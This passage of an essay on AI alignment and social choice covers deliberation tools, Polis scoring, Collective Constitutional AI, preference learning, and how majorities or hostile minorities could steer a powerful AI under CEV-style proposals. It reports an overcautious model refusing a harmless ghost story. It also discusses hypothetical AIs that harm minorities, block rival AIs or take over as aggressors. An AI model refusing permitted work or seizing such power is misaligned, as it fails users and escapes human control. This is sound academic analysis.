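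That is a large gain for an hour's work, but it is a long way from unanimity. Suppose each person independently takes the more popular side with the same probability on every question. For five people to be unanimous 38.6 per cent of the time, that probability has to be about 83 per cent. A group of fifty would then be unanimous on about one question in 14,000. (Real questions vary, and the chance is much higher when nearly everyone agrees to begin with.)

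Minority views had more influence on the statements than on people's opinions. Tessler and colleagues placed each opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement, and estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average. The first statements gave it a weight of 0.29 and the revised ones 0.36, perhaps because most criticism of the first version had come from the minority. But the majority side gained supporters in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority side in only 20 to 26 per cent.

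An AI that measured conflict after such a discussion would therefore find less of it, partly because some of the minority had changed sides. This is worrying if they just gave in rather than being persuaded by good arguments. The researchers found no sign that people moved towards the majority merely because they had seen more statements that favoured it, which is somewhat reassuring.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. On five of nine questions, they found some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. An AI that needed unanimity, or even just an absence of objections, still couldn't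 have acted on any of these questions.

Agreeing on a statement is also much easier than agreeing on an outcome. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it accurately describes their disagreement or because they think the process was fair. All five members of a group could accept "most of us would lower the voting age, but some of us think 16 is too young", but they would still have to settle on a single voting age. The researchers also avoided questions likely to provoke offensive comments, so they hardly tested the hostile preferences that are such a problem for the restriction.

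It is unclear how well the method would work with more people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that seeking the endorsement of a very large group could produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents among 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables ten at a time. This could disadvantage minorities whose members are spread across the tables. If one resident in ten holds a view, its supporters will be alone or nearly alone at most tables, and the view may disappear before the tables are combined. It would be much more likely to survive if those hundred supporters sat together.

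*Habermolt* (2026) gives people AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf, so that they don't have to keep reading and writing as a discussion develops. This is closer to what a restricted AI would do, since a restricted AI would also have to predict what people would accept. But Tessler and colleagues note that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English, so minorities could suffer more than their share of the mistakes.

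*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection to the aim of systems like these. The critic Volpe points out that Habermas didn't think people should steer a discussion towards consensus. A system that rewards statements for winning approval does steer it that way, and might smooth over a disagreement that people had good reason to continue.

### Polis and agreement between groups

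Polis, an online tool, can handle many more people because they mostly vote instead of writing. Participants agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements, and can add their own. According to the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, an algorithm groups participants who tend to vote alike, then looks for statements that all the groups support.

It scores each statement by its group-informed consensus, which is

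∏ (agreesᵍ + 1) / (votesᵍ + 2), multiplied over all groups *g*.

Without the added 1 and 2, each fraction would be the share of a group's votes that were in favour. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the extra numbers make each group's estimate one half before anyone has voted and prevent division by zero.

Suppose 116 people live on Lotte's street. The algorithm finds a group of 98 who like the street lamps and a group of 18 whose bedrooms face the lamps. Everyone votes on two statements.

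| Statement | Large group | Small group | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the lamps on all night | 94 of 98 agree | 1 of 18 agrees | 82% | 95/100 × 2/20 = 0.095 |
| Turn the lamps off at midnight | 69 of 98 agree | 13 of 18 agree | 71% | 70/100 × 14/20 = 0.49 |

More people want the lamps on all night, but turning them off at midnight scores about five times as high. The Computational Democracy Project designed the measure so that even one small group can keep a statement from scoring well if its members are united against it.

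This gives something like a veto to groups, but only to those that Polis's software finds. If the software put all 116 residents in a single group, leaving the lamps on would score 96/118, or 0.81, and turning them off would score 83/118, or 0.70, so the majority would get its way. If Lotte were the only person the lamps kept awake, the software would probably group her with people who like them, and her vote would make almost no difference.

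*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a different score, the lowest level of support in any group, and defines the groups by characteristics such as age, religion, race and political party. The two scores can rank statements differently. Suppose one statement has 90 per cent support in one group and 60 per cent in another, while a second has 70 per cent in both. The first ranks higher when the levels of support are multiplied (0.54 to 0.49), but the second ranks higher by the lowest level of support (70 per cent to 60 per cent). The same choice between totals and worst cases arises in measuring losses.

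### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, trains its models partly on a written list of principles called a "constitution". In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used Polis to let members of the public write one. They recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, although all of them already knew something about generative AI. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant and nonsensical statements, which left 275. Polis's algorithm sorted the voters into two groups.

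The participants agreed about a lot. The median statement scored 0.70, and the best scored 0.96. The researchers kept statements that scored about 0.723 or more. A statement could reach that score with 85 per cent support in both groups, or with unanimous support in one group even if more than a quarter of the other didn't agree. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and not because of a view about how much disagreement is acceptable.

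Contested statements did not make it into the constitution. One said that AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another said that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. An AI under the unanimity version would also leave out both principles, but the conflict between them would remain. A chatbot still gets requests in which one person's liberty threatens other people's welfare, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

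Minorities did well where most people sympathised with them. The public's constitution calls for equal treatment and for accessibility to people with disabilities. A model trained on it showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine social categories tested. But the researchers had seeded the vote with a statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and the final constitution contains nothing like it.

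*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is a little unfair, because the larger group couldn't simply outvote the smaller one, but it reasonably describes what happens to minorities too small or scattered to form their own group.

People can also agree on a rule without foreseeing its effects. One of the successful principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's constitution declined to write one, while the model trained on Anthropic's wrote about a girl alone in a house at night. The voters were probably thinking of menacing robots, but the rule they supported also prevented a ghost story that hardly anyone would object to a stranger reading.

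A thousand Americans are also a tiny sample of the people a powerful AI would affect. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design other ways for the public to take part. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the programme and interviewed some of the teams. They argue that the programme rested on several assumptions that participants rarely stated, and encourage other kinds of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

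### How training on comparisons hides conflict

Chatbots mostly learn what people want by a method that doesn't look for agreement at all. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns raters' choices between answers into a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Developers usually assume that if two answers have scores *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*), a rater will prefer *a* with probability

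e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)).

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 70 per cent of the time. They might all like A slightly better but sometimes waver, or 70 per cent of them might always prefer A while the other 30 per cent find it degrading. The reward model learns the same scores in both cases.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree for reasons the data doesn't record, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is essentially the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to come up.

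In the example of the neighbours' flooded drain, option A cuts off only Lotte, for ten days, while B and C spread shorter losses among more people. Four of the five neighbours prefer A to B, and A beats C 60 per cent of the time if the two who don't mind choose at random. A therefore wins 70 per cent of its comparisons on average, compared with 50 for C and 30 for B. A reward model trained on the neighbours' choices would give A the highest score, and that score would not reflect the harm to Lotte.

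Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford to go.

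More data wouldn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always work out from comparisons alone which answer gives the highest average satisfaction, because a comparison doesn't record how much somebody cares. Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under the Borda count.

Their partial solution is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests hidden disagreement. They tested this on data that compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. A model that judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13 per cent of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions.

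Judging answers by their lowest scores is a cautious policy, much like the no-objection version. It works well when the low scores come from people who have noticed a danger, but it would also penalize an accurate answer about evolution if a few raters hated it.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to protect minorities more directly. Their method sorts raters into groups, trains a reward model for each group, and trains the chatbot to maximise the satisfaction of the worst-off group. They tested it with a language model acting as the raters. When one group was ten times the size of the other, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices correctly 72 per cent of the time and the minority's 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

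They then compared the trained chatbots with the original one. After ordinary training on the ten-to-one data, the chatbot's answers beat the original's 55 per cent of the time by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. With the new method, both figures were higher, at 57.5 per cent for the majority and 60 per cent for the minority.

In another experiment, the majority wanted text with a positive tone and the minority wanted short text. The new method produced text that was both positive and short, but those wishes were compatible. If two groups want opposite things, helping the worse-off group means giving the other group less of what it wants.

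Ordinary training can fall short even if the only goal is a high average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, divide the best average satisfaction that any chatbot could achieve by the average that a training method actually achieves, and call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and a number β represents how reliably people choose the answer they like better. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

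(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

When β is 5, a person who gets satisfaction of 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. The formula then gives about 2.5, so under any method, some population would get only about 40 per cent of the satisfaction it could have had. That share falls as β rises, because people who almost always pick their favourite reveal less about how strongly they feel.

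RLHF's distortion can be about twice this limit when β is large. It can be far higher if developers keep the trained model close to the original, as they usually do. A rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion approaches the limit as β grows.

These are worst cases, and real populations may be much easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a reply from the same year subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". But a group can still do badly when the average result is good. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) therefore examines whether a method can offer the best possible guarantee to many overlapping groups at once.

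### What companies tell their models to do

Chatbots carry out wishes, mostly small ones, so the companies that make them have had to decide what happens when somebody else objects. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, listed preventing serious harm to users "or others" among its goals. In August 2025, OpenAI compared the document with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. OpenAI reported that the participants largely agreed with the document, and it changed some of the rules where they didn't.

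OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says models should follow a chain of command, made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even if this sometimes leads to outcomes that other people object to. OpenAI reasons that if models chose which instructions to follow based on what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for a great many people.

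OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and lists minimising harm among the other values. Models should serve what people value within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. So if Ruth asks for help writing a prayer, Karim's disapproval is no reason to refuse. If she asked for help breaking into his flat, the model should refuse because of the harm, even if Karim had never said he minded.

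Anthropic's own constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. It asks Claude to weigh the benefits of helping against possible harms to users and others, considering how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but shouldn't represent the other side's interests. Each side in a negotiation nearly always opposes some of what the other wants, so opposition alone can't be a reason for Claude to refuse.

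Under the constitution, Claude should act, where feasible, in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, and should take objectors' views seriously. This is closer to the no-objection version. But "reasonably" leaves out people like Bob, who would object to any AI that didn't punish heretics. Claude has to judge which objections are reasonable, much as the builders of a restricted AI would have to decide which preferences count.

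Neither company treats opposition alone as a reason to refuse, or asks its models to look for the option that conflicts least with the wishes of everyone affected. If Ruth and Karim each ask an AI assistant to book the last table at the same restaurant, each assistant tries to book it first.

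## Does the restriction stop a majority from harming a minority?

Majority-imposed harm is serious harm to a minority that happens because a majority wants it or benefits from it. The restriction seems to rule this out. If most people want the AI to hurt a minority, the victims object, which makes the wish contested, and the AI may not act on contested wishes.

The argument is sound, but it only covers harm that the AI carries out. A majority may still be able to harm people itself while the AI does nothing. And if people's representatives bargain over what the AI will do, the prospect of harm can determine who gets what.

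### The AI as instrument

An AI that follows the Condorcet criterion could harm a minority on a majority's behalf. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a 51 per cent bloc whose members agree about everything and think it would be quite nice, all else equal, if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Hurting them beats every alternative by 51 votes to 49, so the AI does it even though the bloc's wish is mild, because the votes don't measure how strongly people want something.

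A version of the criterion by the researcher Scott Garrabrant lets people vote on lotteries as well as definite outcomes, but this doesn't help the minority. If somebody proposes tossing a coin to decide whether to hurt them, the majority prefers hurting them for certain, so the coin toss also loses 51 to 49.

Countries regularly hold majority votes without this happening. According to Cederborg, this is because the winners of an election hold limited powers, other institutions check them, and a large minority can fight back. People who barely care about persecuting their neighbours won't vote for a civil war to do it. A powerful AI could persecute the 49 per cent without the bloc giving up or risking anything, so a faint wish would be enough. Cederborg adds that extrapolation might make solid blocs more important, especially if many people turn out to value agreeing with the majority for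 its own sake.

The example works as long as the same 51 per cent have the same first choice, so it doesn't depend on the unrealistic assumption that they agree about everything. A majority is more likely to share a first choice if it hates the minority than if it wants the minority's property, because its members would disagree about how to divide the property. Suppose three people divide 90 coins by majority vote. A split of 45, 45 and 0 loses to one of 50, 0 and 40, which loses to one of 0, 45 and 45. Every possible split loses to some other, so the Condorcet criterion doesn't require the AI to choose any of them.

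Under the unanimity version of the restriction, the AI leaves the 49 per cent alone because they don't share the bloc's wish, and under the no-objection version it does so because they oppose it. Both versions would protect a minority of one just as well, which is an advantage over majority rule.

The minimal-conflict version protects the minority only under some measures of conflict. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, each of the 51 in the majority loses 1 unit of satisfaction if the AI spares the minority, while each of the 49 in the minority loses 100 if it doesn't.

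| What the AI minimises | Score if it hurts the 49 | Score if it spares them | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people frustrated | 49 | 51 | hurts them |
| Sum of losses | 4,900 | 51 | spares them |
| Largest single loss | 100 | 1 | spares them |

An AI that decides by majority vote satisfies the Condorcet criterion but doesn't protect this minority. Minimising the total loss would protect it, unless the majority outnumbered its victims by more than 100 to one. Minimising the largest individual loss would protect even a single victim, unless someone would hate seeing the victim spared more than the victim would hate being harmed.

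The restriction protects a minority only if the AI counts the minority's wishes. In the 2012 LessWrong thread, the defender of the restriction was willing to ignore anybody whose false beliefs would survive any amount of evidence and intelligence, arguing that such a person has no extrapolated volition. The defender thought almost nobody was like that, but the critic replied that many millions of religious believers might be. They would then have no veto over what the AI did to them, and if they suspected this in advance, they would have good reason to stop the project or build their own AI.

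The victims might also be beings who don't exist yet. Arbital considers the possibility that 90 per cent of people, even after extrapolation, would like to be able to own artificial people and hurt them. If the AI weighs everyone's wishes, the owners' enjoyment might outweigh the horror of the other 10 per cent. Under the no-objection version, one horrified person could stop the AI from making the slaves, but couldn't stop the would-be owners from making them without the AI.

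Arbital's remedy is a series of checks. The AI first works out what everyone's extrapolated volition would have it do. It then works out whether the project's contributors, after extrapolation, would find the result too horrible to allow. They can accept or reject it but not amend it. If they reject it, the AI starts again, leaving out whatever parts of people's volitions would act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors reject this second result too, the AI shuts down.

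The exclusion is partly fair, because people who think it is fine to act without regard for others can hardly complain when they are treated the same way. But artificial people would be safe only if the contributors cared about them, so their protection would depend on the consciences of a small group with a veto that nobody else had.

### The AI as bystander

A majority that can kill a minority by itself doesn't need the AI's help. It only needs the AI to stay out of the way. In the 2012 thread, the defender wanted an AI that acts only on what everyone's extrapolated volition endorses, and the critic answered with this case:

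1. Eighty per cent of people want to kill the other 20 per cent and share out their resources.
2. The 20 per cent want the AI to prevent this, but the 80 per cent don't, so there is no consensus for preventing it.
3. The AI therefore does nothing.
4. The 80 per cent outnumber their victims by four to one, and kill them.

The no-objection version fails in the same way. The 20 per cent want the AI to step in, and the 80 per cent want it to stay out. Each group opposes the other's wish, so the AI may not act on either. It therefore does nothing, which is what the majority wanted. Ruth and Karim kept their courtyard lamp on for the same reason, though it harmed Lotte much less.

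An AI that minimises conflict has to take a side. If it minimises the number of people whose wishes are frustrated, it will not intervene, because intervening would frustrate 80 per cent of people and standing by would frustrate only 20 per cent. If it weighs how much each person loses, it will probably intervene, since the victims would lose their lives and the killers would lose only some extra wealth.

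The defender first replied that people who want to kill a minority are usually misinformed or reasoning badly, so their extrapolated volitions wouldn't endorse the killing and the AI would stop it. The critic asked about killers who had made no mistake and simply wanted more resources. The defender couldn't think of any resource that even one extrapolated person would kill to get more of, because people only need so much of anything. The critic answered that land, energy and computing power can all be exchanged for time. For example, somebody living as a computer simulation could use almost unlimited computing power to live longer, and even very enlightened people might want to.

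The defender is probably right about most people, especially if an AI has made everyone rich. But under the unanimity version, the AI can protect the 20 per cent only if every extrapolated volition wants it to, including those of the killers. A single hostile person can therefore stop the AI from defending anybody, though that person can't make it attack anybody. Even if only one person in a billion still opposed protection after extrapolation, eight people would remain to prevent a consensus.

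Another participant said that people already prevent mass killing fairly well without an AI, and asked why anyone should reject an otherwise useful AI just because it doesn't prevent mass killing. The critic replied that there have been many mass killings, and that they would become the largest cause of death and suffering once people had cured disease.

The AI might also weaken the minority's existing protections. A majority often leaves a minority alone partly because it needs the minority's work. Suppose the 80 per cent ask for machines to do that work, and the 20 per cent are glad to rest and don't object. Once the AI provides the machines, the majority loses nothing when the minority's farms and hospitals close. The minority would have objected if they had foreseen this, so an AI that relied on their present preferences would have helped to make them vulnerable without breaking its rule.

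The defender also asked what moral grounds the AI would have for stepping in. The defender argued that if 80 per cent of people still wanted the killing after extrapolation, stopping them would impose the minority's values on the majority, and would rather the AI left the matter to humans. The critic suggested libertarianism or most kinds of utilitarianism as grounds, and would prefer an AI that followed either of them. The critic seems right that standing by is no more neutral, since it lets the majority impose its values on the minority by force. The minority would then lose everything, whereas the majority would lose one of the things it wants if the AI stopped the killing.

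The defender had said that people who found the AI too passive could build another, but the critic replied that any AI that stays in charge has to prevent rivals from becoming as powerful as it is. If the AI allows successors, its restriction is only temporary and the majority may build the next one, but if it forbids them, the minority can't build a protector. A ban is made more likely by the defender's minimum programme, which was to remove threats to humanity's survival, because a new AI strong enough to restrain 80 per cent of humanity could easily look like such a threat. An AI that enforced the ban and then didn't stop the killing would leave the 20 per cent worse off than if nobody had built it, because without it they might have found another protector.

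### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

A majority that had some reason to fear losing would have to take the minority's wishes seriously. Parliamentary CEV, a version of Yudkowsky's proposal, tries to provide this reason. It borrows a method that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 for a person who isn't sure which moral theory is true.

Newberry and Ord (2021) set out the method in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it seems to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. While they bargain, they believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a party with 51 per cent of the seats thinks it could lose. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, which prevents an option that nearly everyone hates from winning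 by luck. Newberry and Ord argue that the method avoids the tyranny of the majority and encourages compromise.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Forty of her 100 delegates care only about human welfare and want the pie. Thirty care about pigs but not clams, and want the linguine. Twenty think it is always wrong to eat pork. Ten care about both pigs and clams, and want the curry. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, because few rank it first but none strongly opposes it.

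Parliamentary CEV gives a delegate to each person instead of each theory. If the delegates don't reach a deal, each votes for what their own person wants most, and they expect one of those votes, drawn at random, to decide everything. This is the random-dictator baseline. Newberry and Ord don't think "random dictator" is a good name for the whole method, because delegates who make a deal vote for a compromise, but the name does describe what the delegates expect if they don't make one.

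The baseline works well against the 51 per cent bloc. Suppose its members value their favourite future at 100, the same future without the cruelty at 99, and the minority's favourite future at 0. The minority value their own favourite at 100 and the bloc's favourite, which includes the cruelty, at −1,000. Without a deal, the expected value is 0.51 × 100 = 51 for the bloc's members and 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1,000 = −461 for the minority. A compromise worth 60 to everybody would be better for both sides, and the bloc would readily give up the cruelty because it adds only 1 to the value of their favourite future.

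The same uncertainty gives bargaining power to people who strongly want others to suffer. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a few fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and want the AI to punish all heretics as severely as it can. Their delegates will vote for this unless they get a deal they like better. The other delegates believe that even a few votes give the maximum punishment some chance of winning, and they will concede a lot to remove that chance. So they agree to vote for a lesser punishment, which could still be horrific if the AI can think of something far worse.

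In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page accepting the objection. In the note's example, 1 per cent of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If there is no deal, the other 99 per cent face a 99 per cent chance of +1 and a 1 per cent chance of −100, which has an expected value of

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

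The other 99 per cent would do better to give the hostile 1 per cent the entire future in return for being left unharmed than to accept a random dictator. Conceding everything gets them 0, which is slightly better than an expected −0.01. Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

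The example generalises. Let *q* be the hostile share of the population, and let *H* be how many times worse the harm would be than a good future would be good. Without a deal, everyone else can expect (1 − *q*) − *qH*. A good future is worth 1 to them, so the most they would give up for a deal is

1 − [(1 − *q*) − *qH*] = *q*(1 + *H*).

For a hostile 1 per cent, this gives the following results.

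| How bad the harm would be (*H*) | Most that the others would concede |
|---|---|
| 0 (the 1 per cent only want everything for themselves) | 1% of the future's value |
| 1 | 2% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 49 | 50% |
| 99 | all of it |

People gain bargaining power in proportion to how much harm they want to do. Someone who wants a larger share of the galaxy gets very little compared with someone who wants to torture everybody in it. When *H* is more than 99, the others will even accept some harm. If *H* is 10,000, their expected value without a deal is −99.01, so they would agree to a future worth −99, which is almost as bad as the hell in Yudkowsky's example.

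One reader of Cederborg's post suggested that the problem would also arise with five people, one of them a sadist, deciding about cake and spankings. In a group that small, the other four would give up all their cake even if a spanking were only four times as bad as the cake is good (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0).

Refusing to give in to threats wouldn't help, because the fanatics want the punishment for its own sake. Their delegates would vote for it even if nobody had offered them anything. Another reply is that there might be a limit to how bad an outcome can be. If the lesser punishment were already close to that limit, the heretics would gain little by agreeing to it. Cederborg thinks a powerful AI could always devise something much worse than a human can imagine. Even if there were a limit, it would have to be low to solve the problem, since 1 per cent of people can take everything once *H*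 reaches 99.

Future minds might be capable of as much happiness as suffering. *H* would then be about 1, and a hostile 1 per cent could get at most 2 per cent of the future's value. However, the delegates would be bargaining for today's humans, who are probably capable of more suffering than happiness.

Bargaining can even turn a hostile minority into part of a majority. Cederborg describes a variation in which some heretics would convert to escape punishment and others wouldn't. Suppose that out of every 100 people, 2 are fanatics, 49 would convert and 49 would refuse. The fanatics are willing to spare the converts as long as the AI punishes the rest as much as possible. The 49 who would convert don't want to hurt anybody, but without this deal the random-dictator baseline gives them a 2 per cent chance of the worst punishment the AI can devise. If they accept, the deal gets 51 votes. The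 option with the most votes wins, so the AI punishes the 49 who refused to convert. The baseline was supposed to protect 49 per cent of people from the other 51 per cent, but here it leads 51 per cent to vote for harming the other 49.

The designers could tell the delegates that the option with the most votes will win. The fanatics would have no power, but as Cederborg points out, any solid majority could again do whatever it liked to everyone else. The designers could instead allow only Pareto improvements, but the delegates would then have nothing to vote on, because people like Bob would rather have no AI than one that spares heretics.

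Another option is to give people a share of the resources instead of a chance of controlling everything. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version of this for a person who is unsure about morality, in which each moral theory gets some of the person's resources to bargain with. If an AI did the same for people, a hostile 1 per cent would begin with 1 per cent of the resources. But in Yudkowsky's example, hostile people can do 100 times as much harm as others can do good with the same resources. If they are free to use their share against others, they cause 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit of harm, the others produce 0.99 units of good, and the total is −0.01 again. Dividing the resources therefore helps only if people can't use their shares to hurt each other.

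### What it would take to protect the minority

To keep a majority from using the AI to harm a minority, its builders need to count everyone it might hurt, and either give them a veto or compare losses in a way that protects small groups. This is still a rule about preferences, except for the decision about whom to count.

To protect people from a majority that acts without the AI's help, the AI also needs a duty to prevent serious harm, even when the people causing it object. The defender in the 2012 thread could reply that extrapolated volitions would agree on this anyway, but the critic had a good answer to claims of that kind. If the defender is sure that everyone's extrapolated volition would forbid mass killing, writing the ban into the AI changes nothing, and if the defender isn't sure, the minority needs the ban. The best argument against writing it in is that the builders might define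 harm badly and be unable to correct the mistake.

Giving the AI a broad duty to prevent harm creates a serious risk that a majority could again use it against a minority. For example, the majority might say that blasphemy harms everyone who hears it, and ask the AI to prevent it. But if the duty covers only killing, assault and imprisonment, the majority can still refuse to sell the minority food.

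Enforcing even a narrow duty would require a lot of information. An AI that promises to stop anyone from torturing anyone else, including simulated people, may have to watch everybody all the time. The critic accepted this surveillance as necessary to keep the promise, but wanted the AI to be open about its own workings and never reveal what it learned about people. Another participant suggested sending a separate program to inspect each person, report only whether that person was safe, and then destroy itself.

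The duty does not follow from everybody's wish to be protected from being killed, because each member of the 80 per cent wants the AI to protect them personally, and none of them wants it to protect the 20 per cent. The AI could put "Nobody may kill anybody" on everyone's list only by rewriting each person's wish in more general terms than that person would accept. People might agree to the general rule if they didn't know which group they were in, but the 80 per cent do know.

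Bargaining needs a protected baseline under which nobody can have the AI hurt anyone else, whether or not there is a deal. One way to provide this is to give people separate worlds. In Yudkowsky's example, the 99 per cent could then count on 0.99 without a deal, so they would concede at most 0.01. The fanatics would be worse off than under a random dictator, and the builders would have to overrule the fanatics' objections.

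Cederborg proposed the rule about preferences concerning Steve partly to keep the AI from taking on hostile preferences at all. A clever AI that wants to hurt Steve will look for ways around whatever rules protect him, so what it wants for him matters most. This is a good argument against giving an AI a hostile goal and relying on a list of prohibitions to contain it. Evasion is less of a problem if Steve's safety is itself one of the AI's goals.

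An AI with these additions would still respect preferences in many ways. For example, it could let people waive their protection, so that two boxers could have their match. But it would act on one person's wish not to be killed and refuse other people's wish to kill them, however many shared that wish and however strongly they felt. It would choose between these wishes based on what they are about, so its builders would have to decide in advance which kinds of wishes to act on and which to refuse.

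These protections start working only once the AI is running. A commenter on Cederborg's post noted that a powerful group might do better by first killing the people who strongly disagree with it and then negotiating with the rest. A majority that expects the AI has a stronger incentive to do this if the AI would give the minority more power to block what the majority wants.

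## Giving each person a separate domain

A majority and a minority who share a world have to vote, bargain or fight over what happens in it. An AI might prevent this by giving each person a world of their own. Lotte could sleep beside a dark courtyard in one world while Ruth and Karim sat under the lamp in another, and the AI would never have to compare her frustration with theirs.

The idea has a simple mathematical basis. Describe an outcome by a list of components, (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and put person *i* in charge of *x*ᵢ. Suppose each person's wish concerns only their own component, so that it comes true whenever *x*ᵢ falls in some set *A*ᵢ that isn't empty. If every combination of components is feasible, then any outcome in

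*A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ₙ

satisfies everybody, and there is always at least one. The AI doesn't need a vote, a veto or a measure of conflict. But scarcity can make some combinations impossible, and people like Karim care about components that belong to somebody else.

### Freedoms that fit together

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), the philosopher Immanuel Kant held that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. By freedom he meant not being subject to another person's choices. His principle concerns how one person's choices relate to another's choices, not to the other's mere wishes or needs. So Karim's wish that Ruth would stop praying gives him no claim on her, but he would wrong her by locking her out of her flat. The principle doesn't determine whose flat it is. Kant thought people could settle property conclusively only under common laws,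 which an AI would have to supply.

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a formal test for whether rights fit together in *An Essay on Rights* (1994). A set of rights is "compossible" if people can carry out all the duties the rights create, whatever the right-holders choose to do. A right to hold a concert in the courtyard tonight and a right to silence there tonight fail this test. Steiner argued that rights pass reliably only if each one gives a person control over particular things at particular places and times, and no two people's control overlaps. For example, Ruth could have the bench from six to eight and Karim from eight to ten. Rights like these can't clash, but they don't guarantee that anyone will get what they want from them, since it may rain during Ruth's two hours.

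Nozick, whose reply to Sen also put rights before preferences, applied a similar idea to whole communities in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined that anyone could design a world, and that everyone in it could leave for one they had designed themselves. A world would last only if its members had no better world to go to. The nearest real equivalent is a framework in which people found, join and leave communities as they like. A community could require its members to share their property or pray five times a day, but the framework could not. A central authority would settle disputes between communities and protect the right to leave. Nozick admitted that real communities affect their neighbours, that moving is costly, and that some communities would hide the alternatives from their members.

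### Four designs for an AI

In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, most people are uploads (minds that run on computers) who live in self-governing "polises". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked why such a world would stay peaceful. Suppose every new superintelligent AI runs its own polis, and people pick the one they like. Sooner or later one of these AIs will be an aggressor, and it will swallow everyone who doesn't live behind impregnable defences. If each new AI has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance that none has appeared falls to 50 per cent after 69 AIs and to 0.7 per cent after 500. If defences are impregnable, the problem is worse, because the rulers of a "hell polis" could create and torture trillions of victims and nobody could break in to stop them.

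Yudkowsky therefore expected a friendly AI to become a single operating system for the Solar System, the "Sysop". Communities could run their own rules on top of it. A person could do anything with the matter they controlled, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, they would get an error message. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to adopt this arrangement only if it expected good results, rather than have programmers build it in. The AI would have reason not to adopt it if, for instance, nobody could safely trust one system with so much power.

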